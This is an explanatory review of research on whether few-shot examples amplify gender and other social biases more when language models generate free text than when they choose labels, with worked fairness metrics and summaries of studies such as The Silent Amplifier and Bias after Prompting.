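# Why generative models may amplify bias from in-context examples more than classifiers do

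## In-context examples, stereotypes and the forms an answer can take

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. People can give the model a new task by writing a few worked examples in its prompt, followed by an unfinished one. The model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and call each worked example a demonstration. Demonstrations can convey stereotypes as well as the format of a task. If they pair women with nursing and men with surgery, the model's answers may tend to do the same.

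One hypothesis is that in-context examples amplify bias more when a model writes free text or whole records than when it picks a label from a list, and that attempts to correct the bias also have more effect when it writes. The evidence is mostly indirect, and "amplify" refers to several different comparisons in it.

The standard terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, in which Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, with three kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained an instruction and no demonstrations, one-shot prompts contained one demonstration, and few-shot prompts contained as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Fine-tuning, the older alternative, changes the model's weights and usually needs thousands of labelled examples or more. When GPT-3 had to guess the last word of a passage, it was correct 76.2% of the time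 without demonstrations and 86.4% with them. Brown and colleagues think the examples let the model infer that the answer should be exactly one word.

Here is a small few-shot prompt:

```
Sam drives the number 12 route through town. Job: bus driver
Alex keeps the accounts of a small bakery. Job: bookkeeper
Emily is gentle and works on a hospital ward. Job: nurse
Sarah works on a hospital ward and leads the morning round. Job:
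```

The lines about Sam and Alex are harmless. Emily's line relies on a stereotype, because only a woman's name and the word "gentle" suggest that she is a nurse rather than a doctor. Sarah's line is the query.

### Three ways of getting an answer

A classification head is a small output layer on top of a language model that scores each label in a fixed list. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) gives the usual formula for BERT, a model that reads text and does not normally write it:

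$$p(c \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

Here *h* is a list of numbers that summarises the input, *W* holds one row of weights per label, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Maheshwari and Raina (2026) point out in *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* that such a head treats labels as fixed numerical indices. "Nurse" might be number 3, and the head doesn't use the word itself. Everything it has learned about number 3 comes from labelled training data. Pasting Emily's line in front of Sarah's would only give the head a longer text to label, because nothing in its training marks that line as an example to follow.

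Label-restricted prompting puts a generative model to work as a classifier. The prompt goes in as it stands, ending at "Job:", and the experimenter looks only at the probabilities of the allowed labels. In the notation of Guo, Gao and colleagues, in *The Silent Amplifier*, the answer is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \; p_M(y \mid C, x_{test})$$

that is, the label *y* in the set *Y* to which the model *M* gives the highest probability, given the demonstrations *C* and the query. Suppose the model puts 0.30 on "nurse" and 0.20 on "doctor", and spreads the other 0.50 over everything else it might write. If "nurse" and "doctor" are the only labels, that 0.50 drops out, the rescaled probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the answer is "nurse". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this kind of set-up, with prompts that end in "Label:". (Labels of several tokens need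 an extra step. The probability of "bus driver" is that of "bus" times that of "driver" coming next, which puts long labels at a disadvantage, so Brown and colleagues compared probability per token on most of their multiple-choice tasks.)

In free generation, the model continues from "Job:" one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the text it continues. It isn't limited to a list of answers, so it may produce "nurse", "senior registrar" or a paragraph about Sarah's working day. If the prompt leaves out Sarah's line and asks for a new line in the same style, the model also has to invent the name, temperament and work, and any of these, like the job, could pick up the stereotype in Emily's line. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) used prompts of this sort to produce synthetic tables from 20 to 100 demonstrations,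 with 5,000 rows for each setting.

These forms overlap. In *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2024) let their models write up to five tokens and then searched the result for a label. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, five free tokens allow about 3 × 10²³ different strings, but in their occupation task the search reduces them all to eight job titles or a miss. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had a model write short narratives about workers whose gender the prompt left out. They then used label-restricted prompting to measure this free text, having a second model choose between "male", "female" and "none" by likelihood.

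The same model can give different answers to the same question depending on the form the answer takes. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice exam questions to four chat models and compared the option with the highest first-token probability with the option each model named in its written reply. The two disagreed in 10.2% of cases for Mistral 7B and 56.8% for Gemma 7B, although the prompt asked for a single letter. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and part of the mismatch arose because Gemma tended to open with the word "Answer", so its first token didn't indicate a choice. The study didn't test social bias, but it shows that a label and a written answer can't be treated as interchangeable measurements.

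A conventional classification head does not learn from demonstrations in a prompt, so studies of how demonstrations bias classifiers mostly use label-restricted prompting or something close to it. On the occupation task, Aguirre and colleagues gave their language models at most ten demonstrations in the prompt, while their BERT-type classifiers learned from a training set of 183,638 biographies. Tabular foundation models are an exception, because they are built to predict a label from labelled rows in their context without retraining. *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) found that these too can amplify bias. Apart from these models, the comparison here is between two uses of the same generative model, choosing a label and writing free text.

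### What counts as bias

The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) defines "social bias" as different treatment or outcomes for social groups because of long-standing inequalities of power between them. It distinguishes representational harms, such as stereotyping or erasing a group, from allocational harms, such as an unequal distribution of jobs or loans. The harm in Emily's line is representational, but it could become allocational if a bank trained a loan model on thousands of generated records with the same slant.

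Experiments need something to count, and two simple measures do much of the work in research on generated records. Statistical parity difference is the gap between two groups in the rate of a favourable outcome:

$$\mathrm{SPD} = P(y=1 \mid \text{disadvantaged group}) - P(y=1 \mid \text{advantaged group})$$

Say a model writes 100 records of women and 100 of men, and gives a high income to 30 of the women and 50 of the men. The difference in high-income rates is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20. A difference of zero is demographic parity, one of the three group measures that *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses for the table models just mentioned.

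Total variation distance compares two whole distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each outcome, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a reference set is half women and half men, and the generated set is 70% women and 30% men, the distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. The distance doesn't show which group is overrepresented, and calculating it doesn't require choosing a favourable outcome.

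The measures can give completely different results. In the income example, half the generated records are of women and half are of men, so the distance on gender from an evenly split reference is zero. But the parity difference is −0.20, because the records give women lower incomes than men.

### Propagation, amplification and the baseline

Propagation means that a skew in the demonstrations reappears in the output, at any strength. Recasens and colleagues observed it in their synthetic tables, where the generated records followed the skew of the examples. Amplification is the stronger claim that the output is more biased than some baseline. Researchers use three baselines to answer different questions.

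Guo and colleagues subtracted the bias a model shows zero-shot, with no demonstrations, from the bias it shows with them, and found that chosen labels can become more biased. A weakness of this comparison is that adding any demonstrations changes the length and format of the prompt, which alone may shift the output. Recasens and colleagues addressed this by building their reference from a prompt with the same number of demonstrations, all taken from the model's own zero-shot records.

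Amplification can also be measured against the demonstrations themselves, by subtracting their bias from the bias in the model's predictions. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) uses the same subtraction for trained classifiers, with the dataset as the baseline. A positive result means amplification, a negative one means damping, and zero means that the predictions are exactly as biased as the baseline, so a model that scores zero can still be biased.

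The remaining baseline is the real-world rate. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four models write more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 occupations and compared them with US labour statistics, which they treated as a description and not an ideal. They fitted a line relating the generated demographic shares to the real ones. A slope above 1 means that the models exaggerate existing imbalances, while the intercept captures a shift common to all occupations, such as more women in every one. *SPAGBias* (2026), a study of how language models associate places with gender, found a large gap for nursing homes. Men make up roughly a third of nursing-home residents in the United States, but the models gave them an average probability of 2.2%. Both results show how far a model's output can be from real-world rates before the prompt includes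 any stereotyped examples.

Because the baselines differ, one output can be amplified and damped at once. Take the records with a parity difference of −0.20 and suppose the following (invented) values for everything else:

| Baseline | Parity difference of the baseline | The output, at −0.20, is |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot output | −0.05 | amplified by 0.15 |
| Demonstrations | −0.30 | damped by 0.10 |
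| Real-world rate | −0.15 | amplified by 0.05 |

The demonstrations moved the model 60% of the way from −0.05 to −0.30, which is fairly strong propagation. Whether it is also amplification depends on the row. A comparison with the zero-shot baseline will show amplification whenever the demonstrations are skewed in the same direction as the model's own habits, but more strongly, and the model follows them even a little. A finding of "amplification" against zero-shot output and a finding of partial "propagation" from the examples may therefore describe the same behaviour.

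Real data show the same split. Gadhia and colleagues followed one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, through successive stages of training. At every stage after the first, the odds that it made a worker of unspecified gender a woman were higher than in the base model, and by the end they were about three times as high. The model's stories also had a higher share of women than US labour statistics, except in the most heavily male-dominated occupations, where the share was higher than in the base model's stories but not higher than in the workforce.

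A poorly chosen baseline can make a model appear to amplify bias. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared the gender ratios in an image generator's pictures with those in its training data and at first found considerable amplification. But the training captions often stated a person's gender, while the test prompts did not. Once they accounted for such differences, the amplification fell drastically. A comparison between labels and stories risks the same mistake, because the two tasks rarely use the same wording.

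### The hypothesis as three claims

"Generative models amplify bias from examples more than classifiers do" bundles together claims that could be true or false separately:

1. The same demonstrations move the bias of generated output further than they move the bias of chosen labels.
2. The size of the output space, meaning the set of all answers the model is able to give, is the reason.
3. Corrections made through the prompt also move generated output further.

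To test the claim about labels, an experimenter could give one model the same demonstrations in two runs, asking for a label in one and for text or a record in the other. The experimenter would then compare how far the bias in each form of answer moves from its zero-shot level. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest results come from separate studies that use different models and measures. Guo and colleagues mostly report gaps between groups in how accurately a model labels the emotion in a sentence, while Recasens and colleagues report gaps in how often generated people receive a favourable outcome. A gap of 0.10 in accuracy is not comparable to a gap of 0.10 in how often generated people have high incomes, so these results can't show which form of answer moved more.

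The claim about output space could be wrong even if generated answers do shift more than labels. Generated answers are usually longer, they depend on a different rule for turning probabilities into words, and researchers score them with different measures. Any of these differences alone might produce the larger effect. A cleaner test would limit each answer to a single job title and lengthen the list of permitted titles from two to eight to eight hundred. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that harms can persist or re-emerge in long narratives, where context increases the degrees of freedom. That would be expected if the claim were true, but also if length alone were responsible.

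A correction might replace Emily's line with one in which she is a surgeon, or add an instruction to disregard gender. If it cut the gap between groups from 0.40 to 0.20 in generated records and from 0.10 to 0.05 in labels, the absolute reduction would be four times as large for the records. But the correction would have halved the gap in both, and the reduction would be larger for the records only because they started with a larger gap.

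## What a model takes from its examples

Adding Emily's line to the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the line can affect the output only by changing the probabilities the model computes from the text. In one influential account, demonstrations serve as evidence about which task the prompt contains.

### Examples as evidence about the task

The sentences of a document usually belong together. A biography, for instance, moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that predicts such text well has to infer early on what kind of text it is continuing. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, call this hidden kind of text a concept. If a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was", the examples point to a concept that links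 names to nationalities, and "Polish" becomes the likeliest continuation. In symbols:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The second factor is the posterior, the probability of each concept given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to the concept's prior probability, which comes from pretraining, times the probability of the prompt under that concept.

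Suppose a model has just two concepts for the job prompt. A woman who works on a hospital ward is equally likely to be a nurse or a doctor under the neutral concept, but is a nurse 90% of the time under the stereotyped one. The concepts are otherwise identical, and the stereotyped concept has a prior of 0.1. Each line that pairs a woman on a ward with "nurse" then multiplies the odds of the stereotyped concept by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

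| Lines like Emily's | Probability of the stereotyped concept | Probability of "nurse" for Sarah |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.87 |

With a prior of 0.5, a single line would have raised the probability of the stereotyped concept to 0.64. Sam's line doesn't change the probability, because the line is equally likely under both concepts. The word "gentle" could also count as evidence, whatever job came after it, if the stereotyped concept makes the word more likely in a line about a woman. In a related result, Xie and colleagues prove that longer examples reduce the expected error, so both the input and the label carry information.

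Their proof assumes that the pretraining text comes from hidden Markov models (simple generators that step through hidden states and emit a token at each), that the language model fits that text perfectly, and that the prompt's task is among the concepts the model has learned. These assumptions are strong, and as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, the proof doesn't cover arbitrary prompts in natural language.

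Tests on real models have given mixed results. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models the results of biased coin flips and found that the models updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, with most of the error coming from poor priors. The flips also outweighed explicit instructions about the coin's bias. But *Learning Source Structure* (2026) cites work from 2024 that derived a condition every Bayesian predictor must meet on data whose order doesn't matter, and found that language models violate it. The Bayesian account is probably best read as an approximation.

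Even an ideal Bayesian predictor would be uncertain after a handful of examples, so the prior still matters a good deal. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) separates this uncertainty, which shrinks as the context grows, from the error of an imperfectly trained model.

The formula is the same whether the output is a label or a paragraph. The Bayesian account predicts that examples will shift both, but not which will shift more.

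### Labels, inputs and prior knowledge

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether models need correct labels in their demonstrations to match inputs to labels. They used six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. When they replaced the correct labels in the 16 demonstrations with random ones from the same set, performance usually fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, and by 2.6 on average in classification. Performance fell more when they swapped the example inputs for unrelated text, which lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. Min and colleagues concluded that examples mainly show what the inputs look like, which labels exist and how to lay out an answer,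 while the link between input and label can come from pretraining.

This result does not rule out bias, because an average score can stay level while the errors shift from men to women, and a model that relies on its prior also relies on the stereotypes in it. The study also covered no generation tasks. It is hard to give a free-text example a wrong output without also changing what the outputs look like in general.

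Reversed labels, unlike random ones, are consistent evidence for a different task. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the demonstrations, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and vice versa. A model that follows such examples should score well below 50% against the true labels. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the original GPT-3 models did not fall below chance. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, made models rely more on their prior knowledge. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version did not fall below chance.

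Results for newer small models seem to conflict. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of film-review sentences correctly after eight correct demonstrations, but only 47.4% after eight reversed ones. Krishna Kumar takes this as evidence that small models can't flip their labels. But the reversed examples moved the score by 45 points, so they cancelled the model's prior without replacing it. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with about 1.2 billion parameters learned reversed tasks. Part of its evidence is that scores rose with the number of examples, which can happen without a complete reversal.

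Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, measured the two influences separately by running the same prompts with natural labels (sentences about animals labelled "animal") and with the labels exchanged. For each they recorded a margin, the log-probability of the label that the demonstrations support minus that of the other label. Half the sum of the two margins is the part that follows the demonstrations, and half the difference is the part that follows the meaning of the words. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, these parts were 1.07 and 1.10, so with the labels exchanged the model gave both labels nearly equal probability. In the 8-billion-parameter version they were 3.90 and 2.85, so with the labels exchanged the model favoured the label that the demonstrations support by 1.05, or odds of nearly 3 to 1. The larger model had a stronger prior, but its response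 to the demonstrations had increased more.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) found a similar pattern in image-reading models with up to 235 billion parameters. Examples helped when a picture contradicted the answer training had made likely, and the larger models kept improving as the number of examples rose from 16 to 32.

Stereotyped demonstrations usually have an easier job than reversed labels, because they push the model in the direction it already leans. When the examples and the word meanings agreed, the two parts in the 8-billion-parameter model added up to a margin of about 6.7, or odds of more than 800 to 1. The classes here were things like topics, languages and sentiments, so it is an inference that nurses and doctors would behave the same way. If they do, experiments with reversed labels understate how easily examples can strengthen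 an existing bias. (The stronger bias might not show in a chosen label, since a label that is already the likeliest stays the same when it becomes likelier still.)

### Copying

Models respond to examples partly by copying from them. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the text. Some of them, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Sarah's line ends in "Job:", and the earlier occurrences of "Job:" were followed by "bus driver", "bookkeeper" and "nurse".

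Gao and Gao trace a more selective version of this in models with three to four billion parameters. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence into the model's internal representation of its label. At the query, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels that match. About two dozen others suppress the most recent label, which stops the model from repeating it. If the job prompt works the same way, Sarah's line should draw more on Emily's label than on Sam's, because both women work on a ward. The match would be stronger if the stored class includes gender.

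A model that copies from its examples can miss answers it would otherwise get right. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave six models eight demonstrations with the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Liu scored only items whose correct label was missing from the demonstrations. Accuracy on these items was 12% or lower, compared with 51% to 86% for balanced labels. Placing one correct example just before the query raised accuracy to 100%, but placing it at the start of the prompt had no effect.

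When the labels were assorted nonsense words, the models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that this contradicts the Bayesian account, since nonsense labels don't fit any coherent task. A defender of that account could answer that "reply with one of these words" is itself a task that pretraining could plausibly teach.

The models copied phrasing as well as content. With the labels "very positive" and "very negative", the probability that an answer began with "very" rose from below 0.001 to between 0.74 and 0.98, whether the examples were balanced or one-sided. One-sided examples also influenced which word followed "very". A generated paragraph can copy names, adjectives and whole phrases, which is more than the one or two words that fit in a label.

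### The label alone or the whole example

Call the description of a person *x*, the job *y* and the demonstrations *C*. The probability of a complete line is

$$p(x, y \mid C) = p(x \mid C)\; p(y \mid x, C)$$

In a label task the experimenter supplies *x*, so the examples can affect the answer only through the second factor, the conditional distribution. If the model writes the whole line, its output comes from the joint distribution on the left, and the examples also influence who appears, in what role and in what wording. (One simple formula for synthetic data treats that joint distribution as a weighted mixture of the model's prior and the prompt.)

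Suppose a model is given ten demonstrations, eight about men and two about women, in which half of each group are surgeons and half are nurses, and it reproduces these proportions exactly. As a classifier, it labels women and men as surgeons at the same rate, so a test of its labels finds no bias. But if it writes 100 new lines, about 80 will be about men, including 40 of the 50 about surgeons. The statistical parity difference is still zero because half of each group are still surgeons. If the demonstrations call only the women "gentle", the new lines may do that too, and a label test can't detect it because the experimenter wrote the descriptions that the model labels.

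This is the best theoretical reason to expect more bias in generated output. It shows that generation gives bias an extra route, but it does not show that the total bias is larger. The two routes can work against each other, for instance if the model writes about more women than the demonstrations contain but gives them worse jobs.

*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) splits the joint distribution the other way, into the share of each label, *p(y)*, and the inputs that go with each label, *p(x | y)*. It finds that a few demonstrations distort the label shares but leave the inputs for each label largely intact. It estimates the shares by having the model write 100 new inputs from the same prompt and averaging the model's label probabilities for them. With GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and four film reviews as demonstrations, the estimated positive share was above half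 unless all four reviews were negative. Dividing each label's probability by its estimated share raised macro-F1, an accuracy score that weights all classes equally, by up to 27 points. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) tracks how the label shares change with each demonstration, and treats a more surprising example as a larger update.

The evidence that *p(x | y)* is accurate is indirect. The chance that a random positive review ranked above a random negative one was typically over 0.95, although the average F1 score hardly reached 0.8. But a model can rank inputs correctly and still misrepresent each class. For example, a model that generated only female nurses could still rank descriptions of nurses above descriptions of doctors almost perfectly. The result is good evidence that skewed examples change how often each label comes up, but it does little to show that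 the people a model generates for each label would be representative.

### A counterargument from generative training

Generative models can also be less biased than classifiers. A discriminative classifier learns *p(y | x)* directly, so it has little left to learn once a shortcut gives the right answers. Few of the men in CelebA, a collection of face photographs, are blond, so a model learning to recognise blond hair can label most photographs correctly by relying on gender. A generative classifier learns *p(x | y)*, what the whole input looks like for each label, and then picks the label that makes the input most probable, after allowing for how common each label is. It can't rely on gender alone because it has to model the hair as well.

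Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, trained both kinds of classifier from scratch on five benchmarks. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the group with the worst results or, for Camelyon17, on images from a hospital not in the training data.

| Benchmark | Standard discriminative training | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
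| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (faces) | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides) | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier came first on all five, though on CelebA it led the best rival by only half a point. On CivilComments, which tests toxic comment detection, it reached 79.8% on ordinary test data, against 90.6% for standard training. The advantage also depends on the data. When Li and colleagues made the genuine feature less reliable in a simulation, the generative method did consistently worse than the discriminative one.

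Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov (2021), in *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference*, found a similar trade-off. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, supports, contradicts or leaves open another, the hypothesis. "Bias" here means flaws in a dataset that let a model guess the label from the hypothesis alone. The generative version of their model, BART, scored how probable the premise was given the hypothesis and each possible label, and treated all labels as equally likely beforehand. On a hard test that removed the shortcut, the discriminative version's accuracy was 9.7 points lower than on the ordinary test, while the generative version's was 2.4 points higher. But the generative version was less accurate than the discriminative one on both tests, with 70.8% against 90.8% on the ordinary test.

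These results are about how a model learns, but the hypothesis compares two uses of one trained language model, generating and classifying. A generative classifier adjusts its weights on a labelled training set and then labels inputs that someone else supplies, so any skew in the people it would generate doesn't appear in its output.

The order of text and label also matters. Sarah's prompt puts the description first and the job last. Li and colleagues trained a text model in that order on CivilComments, to predict the comment and then its label. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.4%, no better than the 35.7% of a discriminative model of the same size. Only the model trained to predict the comment from the label reached 61.4%.

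The property that protects a generative classifier from bias could also preserve a skew in what it generates. A model that has learned exactly what blond people look like in CelebA would generate mostly blond women, because the dataset contains so few blond men. Asael and colleagues' model was close to unbiased as a classifier, but the premises it wrote were much more alike than human ones, with a self-similarity score of 0.80 against 0.59. When it wrote a premise for "the woman is young" under each of the three labels, two of the three described a woman sitting on a bench.

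## Bias from examples when the model chooses a label

In-context examples can make a model's choice of label less fair, even though the model outputs only the label. The apparent size of the effect depends a good deal on whether a study reports its average or worst result.

### Emotion labels and the worst draw

Guo and colleagues built their main test from template sentences in which a person feels an emotion. They filled in first names and pronouns associated with a gender or race, then had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the sentences in more natural prose. Each tested model labels the resulting 8,640 sentences as joy, anger, sadness or fear. *The Silent Amplifier* came out in March 2026, but the models in this test (GPT-J, GPT-neo, OPT and Llama 2) date from 2021 to 2023 and have 2.7 to 70 billion parameters.

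The examples came from a training set of 400 sentences. Guo and colleagues picked them at random, by similarity to the query, by how predictable the model finds their text, or by a method that weighs relevance against variety. They then compared two groups, *s₁* and *s₂*, with three measures. Here *Y* is the true emotion and *Ŷ* is the model's label:

$$\mathrm{AvgGF} = \left| P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid s_1) - P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid s_2) \right|$$

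$$\mathrm{MaxTG} = \max_{y} \left| P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y, s_1) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y, s_2) \right|$$

$$\mathrm{MaxFG} = \max_{y,\; \hat{y} \neq y} \left| P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid Y=y, s_1) - P(\hat{Y}=\hat{y} \mid Y=y, s_2) \right|$$

AvgGF is the gap in overall accuracy. MaxTG is the largest gap in recall for any emotion, where recall is the share of sentences with that emotion that the model labels correctly. MaxFG is the largest gap in how often the model makes a particular mistake, such as labelling sadness as fear. All three are absolute values, so they don't show which group does worse.

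The most striking result concerns OPT-6.7B, the model whose bias varied most from one random draw of examples to the next. These are its recall figures for sentences about women and men:

| Emotion | Women, no examples | Men, no examples | Women, with examples | Men, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Fear | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Joy | 0.83 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
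| Sadness | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Without examples, the model recognised sadness somewhat better in sentences about men. With examples, it recognised 88% of the sad sentences about women but only 42% of those about men, and it labelled 54% of the sad sentences about men as fear. Guo and colleagues attribute this to a spurious correlation, in which the model treats gender as a clue to emotion. They note that the pattern matches earlier research, which found that language models stereotype women as sad.

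The other gaps in the table shrank, which is evidence against simple amplification. The gap on anger fell from 0.32 to 0.09 and the gaps on fear and joy disappeared, so the average of the four gaps fell from 0.21 to 0.14. MaxTG rose from 0.32 to 0.46 because it measures only the largest gap, which was on anger without examples and on sadness with them. The gap in overall accuracy also rose, from about 0.03 to 0.14 if the four emotions are equally common. It was small without examples because the model did better on men for two emotions and on women for the other two, and these differences nearly cancelled out.

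### Amplification or variance

The sadness result is also an extreme case. OPT-6.7B's MaxTG averaged 0.18 across all its random draws of examples, with a standard deviation of 0.09 and a maximum of 0.468. Guo and colleagues base their claim of amplification mainly on such maxima. Random examples raised the models' maximum gender or race bias to varying degrees, but the average across draws often fell below the zero-shot level.

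The maximum across runs rises when results become more scattered, even if they are no worse on average. Suppose that MaxTG averages 0.18 both with and without examples, but has a standard deviation of 0.09 with them and 0.05 without. If the results follow a normal distribution, the highest of ten runs will be about 0.32 with examples and 0.26 without. Adding examples almost inevitably adds some scatter, since a zero-shot prompt has no examples to vary.

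MaxTG also reflects chance differences. Suppose a model recognises every emotion 80% of the time in both women and men, and the test has 25 sentences for each combination of gender and emotion, which is about what the study's development set of 200 sentences would give. The largest of the four gaps would still average about 0.17. With random examples, the four models in the study's main comparison averaged between 0.14 and 0.18. If the test was that small, these averages are poor evidence of any bias. However, the same noise would affect the zero-shot results, so it wouldn't by itself create a difference between them and the results with random examples.

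The maximum bias matters to anyone who uses these prompts. A company that writes one set of examples and uses it for every query could happen to pick a set that produces high bias, and its accuracy figures may not show the problem. For OPT-13B, every selection method produced some sets of examples with both high accuracy and high bias.

Choosing examples more cleverly doesn't reliably help. On the emotion sentences, GPT-neo had an average MaxFG of 0.20 with random examples and 0.13 with the relevant-and-varied ones. On toxic comments the order was reversed, with 0.06 for random examples and 0.18 for the others. (Guo and colleagues also propose a trained prefix for the prompt that reduces the bias.)

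### Stereotyped examples in a pronoun task

Unlike studies that use random examples, *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) deliberately varied the stereotypes in its examples. It used WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun. In half of them, grammar or meaning makes clear who the pronoun refers to, as in "The carpenter thanked the nurse and gave her a chair." The other half are ambiguous, as in "The carpenter thanked the nurse because she had finished early."

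The model answered in two formats. In the next-token format, the prompt continued with "The pronoun 'she' refers to the", and the researchers compared the probabilities of the two occupations. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt asked whom the pronoun refers to and offered the two occupations and "Unknown" in random order. For each occupation *o*, selection bias is the difference in how often the model chooses it with male and female pronouns:

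$$\mathrm{SB}(o) = P(\text{choose } o \mid \text{male pronoun}) - P(\text{choose } o \mid \text{female pronoun})$$

The overall score is the average of the absolute value |SB(*o*)| across 40 occupations, so that a bias towards male carpenters doesn't cancel out a bias towards female nurses. A score of 0% means that the pronoun's gender makes no difference.

Changing the format had more effect than adding three examples. Llama 3 8B scored 36.9% in the next-token format, 27.8% on multiple-choice questions without examples and 25.7% with three examples. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 22.0%, 9.9% and 11.2% in the same three conditions. The examples were balanced, with one stereotyped sentence, one that went against the stereotype and one whose correct answer was "Unknown".

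In the 8B model, almost all of the improvement came from sentences with a definite answer. Its bias on those sentences fell from 27.7% in the next-token format to 7.3% on zero-shot questions, while its accuracy rose from 81% to 95%. On ambiguous sentences, its bias rose slightly, from 46.0% to 48.7%. The question format seems to have helped the model work out the grammar and so rely less on stereotypes, but where the grammar gave no answer, the stereotypes were as strong as before.

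Sivakumar and colleagues then gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 examples. Every pronoun fit the stereotype of the occupation in the stereotyped sets and went against it in the anti-stereotyped sets. The neutral sets mixed both kinds of example in nearly equal parts with ambiguous sentences answered "Unknown". The table gives the bias in per cent, which was 27.79% with no examples. The last column is the difference between the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sets.

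| Examples | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Neutral | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27.08 | 24.30 | 26.28 | 2.78 |
| 40 | 30.82 | 25.42 | 20.58 | 5.40 |
| 60 | 30.15 | 22.15 | 21.24 | 8.00 |
| 80 | 28.75 | 19.30 | 22.13 | 9.45 |
| 100 | 30.64 | 20.55 | 18.25 | 10.09 |

Adding 100 stereotyped examples raised the bias score by less than 3 points over the zero-shot score. Comparing the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sets better measures the effect of the stereotypes, because both prompts have the same length and format. The difference between the two sets grew each time examples were added, from about 3 points with 20 examples to 10 with 100.

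Ten points is still a small effect for 100 examples with the same bias. One likely reason is that the stereotyped examples in this task are also correct. If the answer to the sentence about the carpenter and the nurse is "nurse", the example supports "follow the grammar" as well as it supports "assume that nurses are women". If a model already relies on grammar, most of the examples will reinforce the harmless rule. Anti-stereotyped examples also fit that rule, and accuracy stayed above 90% with 100 examples of either kind.

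The neutral sets produced the lowest bias at 100 examples, but accuracy on the sentences with a definite answer fell to 83%. Perhaps the model had learned to answer "Unknown" more often, which would lower both its bias on ambiguous sentences and its accuracy on sentences with a definite answer.

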